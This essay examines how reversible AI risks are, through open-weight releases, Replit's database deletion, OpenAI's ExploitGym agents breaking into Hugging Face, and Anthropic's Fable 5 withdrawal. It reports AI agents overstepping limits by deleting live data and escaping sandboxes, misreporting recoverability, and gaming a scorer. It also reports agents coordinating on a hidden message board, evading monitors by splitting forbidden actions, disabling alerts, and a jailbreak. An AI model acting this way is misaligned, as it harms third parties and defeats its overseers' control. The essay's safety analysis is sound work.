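Publishing is better than withholding only above this rate. With invented figures of 10 for V and 4 for N, the threshold is 0.525 a year, so the developer should publish if adversaries would take less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. At Commey's baseline they take 1.05 years, so the developer should publish.

There may be no threshold. If N is zero or less, publication does no good even when every sophisticated adversary already has an equivalent model. So a developer whose release would mainly help casual criminals can't justify it by showing that foreign spies already have an equivalent model. If N is greater than V, publication is better no matter how slow the adversaries are.

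### The separate cost of irreversibility

Commey counts ordinary misuse as a harm that continues year after year, and adds a separate, one-off term for losses that come from being unable to recall the copies. In the invented example, raising that term by 2 would reduce N from 4 to 2 and move the threshold to 1.4. Publication would then be better only if adversaries found substitutes within about eight and a half months on average. At the baseline of 1.05 years, the developer should now withhold the model, even though only the estimate of irreversible loss has changed.

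Controlled access can cause irreversible harm too. Someone may breach the provider's security, or a government may take control of the provider and use the model for its own purposes. Commey sets this harm at zero in his baseline and varies it later.

His full calculation compares four policies. At the baseline, the best policy is to give selected defenders early access and publish afterwards, which scores −1.067 on his scale. Publishing at once with safeguards scores −1.112, controlled access −1.459, and publishing with almost no restrictions −1.955. The score for publishing at once with safeguards includes an irreversible loss of 0.38. If that loss were above about 0.73, controlled access would score better. Nobody has measured the loss, so two people who agreed about everything else could reasonably choose opposite policies.

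### How much the ranking depends on the inputs

Commey also ran the calculation with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access followed by publication in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted publication in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them.

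The assumed level of casual misuse makes a particularly large difference. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the cases where he assumed the least misuse and 38.2% of those where he assumed the most. Assuming greater benefits from openness lowers the share by about as much.

He kept the discount rate fixed, although it also affects the result. At 5% a year instead of 35%, withholding would prevent only about 5% of the harm from sophisticated adversaries, because a year's delay matters less when later years count almost equally. A lower rate would also increase the total benefits of openness but leave the one-off irreversible loss the same. The model would then favour publication more often, unless its user also raised the estimate of that loss to reflect how long the copies will last.

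Commey's baseline assumes that removable safeguards still deter 62% of casual misuse, because many people will not bother to remove them. If simple tricks defeat GLM-5.3's safeguards at least 64% of the time, that assumption is probably too generous for this model, though the two figures measure different things, since some people who could get past a safeguard will never try. AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones by a few months does not supply the missing rates either because, as Commey points out, a gap between release dates is not the time that a particular criminal or hospital needs to get a model working.

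No one knows how many attackers have used GLM-5.3 who could not have attacked without it, or how many defenders have used it to fix something. Those two numbers matter more to the dispute than the skills of foreign intelligence services, because those services probably already had substitutes for it.

Commey's approach also has a problem when several companies publish models. He takes the rate at which people find substitutes as given, but that rate depends partly on what other developers have released. Z.ai could defend GLM-5.3 by saying that a rival would soon have published something similar, and the rival could later defend its own release by pointing to GLM-5.3. Each might be right that its own decision had little effect, even if the public would have been safer had both waited.

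## Agents that act on real systems: Replit in 2025 and Hugging Face in 2026

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can switch the model off at any time, which prevents further actions but doesn't undo what an agent has already done. A chatbot mostly affects the world through people, who read its answers and decide how to act on them, while an agent deletes files, sends messages and moves money itself.

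### What an agent leaves behind

How much the owner can undo depends on what the agent did:

- **Actions that revert completely:** An agent edits a document, and the software has kept the old version. Restoring that version leaves everything as it was.
- **Actions that need a second action to compensate:** An agent charges a customer twice. The company can refund the money, but the customer may have gone overdrawn in the meantime.
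- **Actions that nobody can take back:** An agent sends a confidential price list to a competitor. As Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, points out, someone who has read an email cannot unread it.

One task can include all three. Suppose a customer complains about a missing parcel, and the shop's agent confuses her with another customer of the same name. It marks the wrong order as lost, refunds the wrong person and emails that person an apology containing the first customer's address. The shop can restore the order record exactly. It can ask for the refund back, though the recipient may refuse or may have already spent it. It cannot undo the disclosure of the address once the recipient has read the email.

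How easily an agent's action can be undone also depends on preparation and on who controls the affected system. Vanlightly gives the example of an agent that deletes a server holding live customer data, which may be a disaster or a nuisance depending on whether anyone made a backup. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* quotes Devvret Rishi of the security company Rubrik, who warns that bank transfers and other actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to undo.

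The owner also can't count on the agent to repair its own mistakes. Vanlightly describes a man who asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and each later command destroyed a file. When the man asked for his files back, the agent looked for them in the folder that had never existed. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to depend on people and systems separate from the agent, because the agent is still confused when it tries to repair the damage.

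### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds software for people who describe what they want. In July 2025, it deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneur community SaaStr, during a "code freeze", when it was not supposed to change anything. According to Tom's Hardware, he lost records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database, so he could not roll it back. He tried anyway and later wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduces, that "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reported instead that he recovered the data manually, but in both accounts he got it back. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. A Replit spokesman, Patrick Purvis, told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated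 its answer.

The episode contains both errors. Before the deletion, the agent could erase live data and the only safeguard was a written instruction, which was too little protection against a possibly irreversible loss. The data did come back, but Replit's rollback discards every change made after the chosen checkpoint, so a busy shop that used it could lose a day's orders. After the deletion, the agent overstated how irreversible the loss was. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have spent weeks rebuilding the database or given up on it, and a loss he could in practice reverse would have become permanent.

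The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and when Lemkin asked it to rate the catastrophe out of 100, it answered 95. News reports quoted these remarks widely, but they are poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because the same system had just been wrong about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund, SFist (2025) reported. Lemkin kept using the product. Over the following weekend, Replit began separating each customer's test database from the live one, so that an agent working on the test database could not damage live data. It also improved its rollback system and added a planning-only mode for the agent. Purvis said the company had made the agent search Replit's documentation before answering such questions. Separating the databases makes a serious deletion less likely, and searching the documentation makes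 customers less likely to abandon data that still exists.

### OpenAI's decision to run the evaluation

Replit's agent damaged its user's data. A year later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack to decide what safeguards they need. One of its tests, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden text. In July 2026 OpenAI gave the test to several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It ran them without the filters that normally stop its products from helping with dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability.

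It relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer cut off from the internet. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it described the environment as "highly isolated", except that agents could install software through a service on OpenAI's own network. A developer can undo what an agent did in a sandbox by deleting the virtual computer, so testing a dangerous model there is reasonable, but only as long as the agent cannot get out.

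OpenAI had reason to doubt this before July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training had turned the installation service into a message board, although they were supposed to work alone, and had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced the alert to the message board and decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

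On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. OpenAI's security team closed one route the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. Evaluations then resumed. The people leading this response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although some colleagues had known for weeks. OpenAI in effect treated the escape as a fault it could fix and, if necessary, fix again. By 8 July agents had found a new way out and built another message board.

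### The break-in

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the non-profit Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what happened next. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and that about 1,200 of them used the new message board. Those 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

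Most of these agents had tasks they could not complete. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden texts without solving the tasks. But they had read that the scoring program would also check how they had found each text, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. The attack could not have helped them, because OpenAI's version of the program did not check how they had found the texts.

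On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. The next day agents used previously unknown flaws to run their own programs on the company's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator control of several groups of servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this stage quickly joined the attack, often after writing that it was unethical or outside their task. Some refused, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

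Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered the connection after it asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some passwords that OpenAI's agents had obtained, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the break-in.

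The outside investigation mainly covered the week to 13 July. The researchers took no payment, but they did not check OpenAI's separate report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, though the researchers wrote that, except where noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### What the companies stopped, repaired and left

| | What the companies did | What remained |
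|---|---|---|
| **The agents** | OpenAI stopped the test runs, then deactivated and encrypted the prototype. | Everything the agents had done outside OpenAI. |
| **Hugging Face's servers** | Hugging Face removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected machines. | The cost of the work. |
| **Passwords and keys** | Hugging Face cancelled and replaced them. | Whatever the agents had reached while they worked. |
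| **Private data** | Hugging Face assessed whose data the agents had reached. | Agents had already seen it and published some of it. |
| **Four accounts on other services** | OpenAI undertook to notify the services' owners. | The agents had read two accounts and used two for the attack. |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered the public models and datasets on its site. This was fortunate because people download those files and copy them elsewhere, so the company could not have recalled a corrupted model, just as Microsoft could not recall WizardLM 2. But the agents did copy some private evaluation data into a public dataset, and no one can be sure who saw it there.

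Repairing the servers took more work than the damage alone required, because the agents had scattered pieces of test code across Hugging Face's systems and staff struggled to tell these from hostile programs. When staff were unsure about a machine, they rebuilt it. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that they replaced about a third of the company's infrastructure this way. Some of those machines may have been clean, but treating them as safe would have been risky.

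The Hugging Face incident could have been much worse. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed, and that the agents ran destructive commands against cloud systems only as simulations. Hugging Face could use the record of these actions to reconstruct the incident in hours, which would usually have taken days.

Hugging Face and the owners of the other accounts had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, yet they had to do much of the repair. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) leaves open who is liable.

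### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had already paused one model that year because of what it did as an agent. The company had built it to work alone for very long periods and had given a limited number of staff access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that someone asked the model to work on a public contest to find a faster way to train a small language model, and to post the results only on the company's internal messaging system. The contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and submitted its method to the contest's page.

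OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other competitors had already read it. The next six record-setting entries all cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. This did little harm because the method was only a good idea. If the model had posted customers' records instead, closing the page would not have stopped them from spreading either.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI suspended internal access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to retain instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that tracks a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. The company presented this as evidence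 for learning through gradual deployment, which is fair because few people had access, OpenAI found the problem early, and it could reverse the pause once it had learned enough.

It published that account on 20 July, the day it realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had deliberately left the new safeguards off during the ExploitGym test because it was measuring hacking skills. That is a good reason to leave off a filter that blocks hacking, but not a monitor that only alerts staff, because such a monitor would not have lowered the scores. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, although it had improved that monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

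OpenAI's response covered much more than the one prototype. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately paused research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. The company also stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

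According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. The company said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in. It had separately concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, presented a "Critical" hacking risk, and its policy required a pause at that level. But it acknowledged that the break-in had made the work more urgent, and people calling for the whole industry to slow down that year also cited the break-in.

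Pausing a training run is easy to reverse, because the company can keep the partly trained weights and continue later. But OpenAI could not get back the research time, and its competitors did not have to stop. The pause had option value because OpenAI used it to test its safeguards and the behaviour of smaller models.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He argues that the company's practices endanger the public and are therefore a "public nuisance" under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits they produced.

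The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the agents broke into other systems, including foreign government health databases. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had added.

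No court has ruled on these claims, and a count of 80 gives little indication of how serious each case was. OpenAI's timeline supports part of the state's argument, since agents that had escaped in May and June were likely to escape again. It is less clear that anyone could have foreseen hundreds of them joining an attack on an outside company. OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. But a developer can recognise, without predicting how an agent will escape, that deleting the sandbox does not undo what the agent does outside it.

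### Designs that make actions reversible

The simplest protection is a snapshot, a saved copy of a system from before the agent changed it. Replit's agent saves checkpoints as it works, and a customer can return to any of them with one click, according to Replit's documentation. A snapshot has to include everything that changed together. Neon, which sells databases, explains that restoring an application's code without its data may leave the two incompatible, so it recommends saving both each time an agent modifies the application. In August 2025 Rubrik released a product that takes snapshots of a company's files, databases and settings and can reverse an agent's changes to them.

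Snapshots are easy to take, but they can restore only the systems that someone copied. Restoring one can also erase other people's later work, as happened in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. A detailed log can help. Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC suggests leaving critical steps, such as closing an account, to an ordinary program that follows fixed instructions. The program would also write an "undo file" that records either the original state or the exact operation that would restore it, so that someone could reverse one step without undoing the rest.

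An action that nobody can undo needs protection beforehand, and one method is to delay it. CJ Combs, a consultant who spoke to IT Brew, helped a cleaning company install an agent that updates records of completed jobs. He worried that it might overwrite a correct record and affect someone's pay, so he added a second agent that puts new records in a temporary store and notifies an employee, who can cancel a mistake. Replit now uses a similar delay. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes an arrangement in which changes go to the test database and the developer moves them to the live one by hand. But holding an email in a queue for ten minutes adds no safety if nobody reads it during that time.

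Another method is to require a person's approval before the final step. Combs did this with an agent that arranges sales meetings. The agent now shows the proposed schedule and asks for confirmation. In the example of the missing parcel, the shop could let the agent correct the order record but hold the refund and the email until an employee has checked the name.

For approval to work, the agent has to know whose approval counts. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. A person who sees only one step at a time may also miss what the steps add up to. OpenAI's long-running model once evaded a security check by splitting a forbidden action into parts that each looked acceptable, which is why the company now monitors whole sessions. The agent must also be unable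 to interfere with the monitor. Boone reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### What the protections achieve and cost

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the systems around it while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. That is a large effect from safeguards the company already had, but the test doesn't measure how much anyone could recover after an attack. A company running 100,000 agents could still expect some of them to get past these safeguards.

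OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, though this varies considerably between tasks. The company says moving research to more secure systems has also caused "great cost and delays", but it has not published a figure. The first version of its session monitor interrupted staff unnecessarily, and the company has been adjusting it since.

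Suppose that an agent takes 200 actions in an hour, four of them irreversible, and that a person needs one minute to check each action before approving it. Checking all 200 would take three hours and 20 minutes, so the agent would spend most of its time waiting, and the person would probably start approving requests without reading them. Checking only the irreversible actions would take four minutes, but someone would have to identify them correctly first. A company that relied on ratings like those in Waghmare and Sufi's draft, which their reviewer often found too optimistic, could let an irreversible action through unchecked.

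Monitoring agents after they act takes less staff time than checking each action beforehand, but it stops problems later. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its system detects suspicious activity, and expects them to pause the agents if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An hour would have been soon enough to prevent much of the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents took up to 13 hours to gain control of several groups of servers. But an hour is too long when a password has leaked or an email has gone to the wrong person, so actions that risk either still need a check beforehand, even though the agent has to wait.

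## Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5: restricted access and a forced withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at breaking into software. Switching the model off would not have undone a break-in a customer had already carried out with it, so Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders. Two months later Anthropic launched Fable 5, a similarly capable model with strong safeguards, for general use. Three days later, the US government forced the company to withdraw it.

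### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with a programme for defenders. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

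Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and feared some of them would be less careful. It wanted defenders to repair the most important software before then. Its launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and it also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use.

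Anthropic also needed time to build safeguards, which it planned to try first on a less dangerous model. This was a good use of option value, because the company could learn how well the safeguards worked while a failure would do only limited harm.

Observers disagree about how exceptional Mythos Preview was. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but could not tell how much better it was at finding them in practice.

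### What a head start has to achieve

Early access does not protect anyone by itself. Defenders have to deploy a fix before adversaries get hold of a comparable model and before the developer releases its own to everyone. Commey, whose model of open releases also covers this case, gives the probability that a typical defender succeeds:

m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m+s)t))

Here m is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy protection, s is the yearly rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and t is the length of the window in years. The fraction m/(m + s) is the chance that the defender would finish before the adversary if the window never closed. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

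| Assumptions | Two months | One year | No time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Illustrative values:** m = 2, s = 0.95 | 26% | 64% | 68% |
| **Commey's baseline:** m = 2.5, s = 0.95 | 32% | 70% | 72% |
| **Faster adversaries:** m = 2, s = 2.6 | 23% | 43% | 43% |
| **Slow defenders, very fast adversaries:** m = 0.5, s = 4 | 6% | 11% | 11% |

With m at 2, defenders take six months on average, so most will not have finished after two months, however fast the adversaries are. Faster adversaries therefore hardly change the two-month figure, but they reduce the one-year figure by a third. Commey uses the values in the last row to show that a long window can be almost useless. If defenders are slow enough, even an unlimited window gives them only a one-in-nine chance.

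An s of 2.6 corresponds to an average of about 140 days, the time between the Mythos announcement and Z.ai's publication of the GLM-5.3 weights. One release cannot establish an average, and GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models, but the release suggests that 0.95 may be too low. The formula also assumes that every fix works and that none of the selected defenders leaks the model.

The two-month column may understate the window for Fable 5's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic launched the model after 63 days, but its safeguards were meant to keep those abilities from the public. If they worked, the window stayed open after the launch.

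### What Project Glasswing fixed

The best results came from companies repairing their own products. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times the usual number of patches.

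Progress was slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes running totals. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the May figures, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| **Possible flaws found** | 23,019 | 37,966 |
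| **Reported to maintainers** | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| **Patched** | 97 | 629 |
| **Patched, as a share of those reported** | 6% | 12% |

These totals allow a rough check on m. If all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, which is a generous assumption, maintainers had patched 39% of those reports after more than five months. An m of 2 would predict about 59%. An m of 1.1 fits the 39%, and it lowers the chance of a successful head start to about 16% for two months and 47% for a year. Anthropic may have missed some patches, which would make the true rate higher, but a published patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic does not know how many have.

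Most of the delay comes from people checking and fixing what the model finds. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of those. In May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. Maintainers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details. Fable 5 came out less than 90 days after the programme began, so even flaws reported on the first day were still within that period.

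Slow reporting has drawbacks too. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. He also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. In November he concluded that the results looked like "a staggering failure", because Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)). That comparison is too harsh, because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has told them about, and Anthropic had reported only about an eighth of its findings. The ledger also lags behind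 Anthropic's total of patched flaws, which rose from 421 to 629 between early September and early November, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

Neither count includes what companies fixed in their own software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the programme, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may patch their products without announcing it. Project Glasswing may therefore have given large software companies a head start while helping volunteer-maintained projects much less.

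In October Anthropic began offering free vulnerability scans to open-source projects that request them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) identifies the shortage of human reviewers as the company's main constraint. The service leaves more of the checking to maintainers, and early results were mixed. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

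### The launch of Fable 5

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it launched Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had changed its position. The same day, Anthropic gave Project Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reported that Anthropic had expanded the programme in early June to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries.

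According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. Fable 5's most important protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic set them to also block many requests that were probably harmless. It knew this would annoy programmers, but anyone who got slightly past the classifiers would usually reach only harmless material.

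The company expected people to find some jailbreaks, or ways around the safeguards, and planned to detect and close them. It also kept customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

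This plan relied on Anthropic's ability to correct a hosted model. It was reasonable for narrow jailbreaks that gave an attacker little help, but it would have been much riskier for a universal jailbreak, which an attacker could use to steal data before Anthropic noticed.

### The withdrawal

The government's order of 12 June followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could use such a jailbreak. Bove also cites Politico's reporting that Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

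Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence. It later repeated the Amazon researchers' work with other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, other models could already be used to do what the researchers had done, so withdrawing Fable 5 gave defenders no extra time. Anthropic ran these tests itself, although it carried out the wider review with the government and Amazon.

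On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted ordinary programming more often. Anthropic said government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

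A temporary shutdown was a sensible kind of precaution because, unlike a major cyberattack, it could be reversed. It also had option value, since officials could investigate while the model was off. But repeating the researchers' prompts on older models should take days at most, and Anthropic had already identified other models with the same abilities by the evening of the order. Keeping Fable 5 offline for eighteen days is harder to justify, unless the government had evidence it has not made public.

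Anthropic has since proposed that the industry grade jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, and how easy they are to use and discover. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. An agreed scale could help governments reserve shutdowns for serious cases, though a company scoring jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to be lenient.

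### What the withdrawal could and could not undo

The withdrawal took effect within hours, but it also cut off Americans, whom the order did not cover. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, recommends that AI companies and their customers consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would make a future withdrawal less disruptive but would reduce users' privacy.

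People had used Fable 5 for more than three days before the withdrawal, and afterwards they still had whatever it had written for them, including any code or descriptions of software flaws. Anthropic could only look for signs of misuse in the data it had retained. On 12 June it said that it knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm.

MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reported that Anthropic would include Fable 5 in subscribers' plans from 9 to 22 June and charge separately for it afterwards. Subscribers had access for less than four of those 14 days. When the model returned, Anthropic offered most subscribers another week, but let them use only half of their usual allowance on it. Subscribers could keep working with Anthropic's other models while Fable 5 was unavailable.

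Defenders were affected too, because the order also covered Mythos 5. Some US organisations went without it for two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including foreign ones. They could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention, so the interruption probably slowed their work without stopping it.

No public figures seem to exist for how much revenue Anthropic lost or how many customers switched to a rival. OpenAI and Google had eighteen days to win customers over, but the episode did not visibly change their position. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, before the withdrawal, and considerably higher when its shares began trading in November. The withdrawal may still have hurt the company, which might have grown even faster without it.

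Some of the effects outlasted the shutdown. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff time and computing power for testing. Bove observes that investors also had to consider that the government might switch off Anthropic's models again. Restoring Fable 5 could not remove that concern, because investors had seen how quickly a shutdown could happen.

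### Whether the restriction was marketing

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He denied in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Garrity also wondered whether the programme was mainly marketing. Of the 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, he had found only two that anyone had exploited in real attacks.

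That last figure is inconclusive, because there would be few attacks whether the flaws were unimportant or defenders had fixed the important ones in time. Epoch AI's review is compatible with Schneier's doubts about finding flaws, but it supports Anthropic's claim about exploiting them. According to Anthropic's May update, the UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage cyberattacks.

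Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details at first. In April it said that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so publishing them would have helped attackers. Instead, it has published a coded fingerprint of each of several thousand findings. When it releases the details, anyone can check them against the fingerprints to confirm that the company has not rewritten them. Until then, outsiders have to trust Anthropic about how serious a finding is.

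Simon Willison, a programmer who does not work for Anthropic, agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare and thought the restriction was justified (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). The restriction could have been both necessary and good publicity. Within about two months, Anthropic was selling Fable 5 to the public for less than half of Mythos Preview's price, which counts against the idea that it wanted to keep the model scarce for profit.

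### Whether it favoured large firms

Most of the launch partners were among the world's largest companies, which already had money and staff for security. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) described the arrangement as a departure from how companies had previously released leading closed models. A small software company that competed with one of the partners had to wait while its rival used a better tool. Commey adds that a developer can profit from restricted access through customers' dependence on it, even if the restriction does not improve security, so the developer may restrict a model more than is good for society.

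Anthropic replies that billions of people use these companies' software, so a flaw fixed at Microsoft or Apple also protects a small hospital. This is a strong argument for choosing them first, if the hospital installs the updates. The argument does not apply to software that the partners do not make or maintain. Likewise, in Commey's model, a selected group can stand in for wider access only if it covers much of the software at risk and deploys its fixes quickly.

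Anthropic tried to reach smaller organisations by giving $4 million to open-source security groups and, in October, replacing the single partner programme with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. But the donation was small compared with the $100 million of free use, and the November figures suggest that open-source projects needed people to check and write patches more than another way to find flaws.

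## Publishing what a model has found: the cryptography results of 2026

Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off and on again, but no company can take back a discovery once other people have read about it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used their models to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that nobody was using yet. In November it published results on lattice cryptography, which already protects much internet traffic. Both companies also found weaknesses in other cryptography that people rely on today, but reported those to the US government instead of publishing them.

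### Why nobody can take back a disclosure

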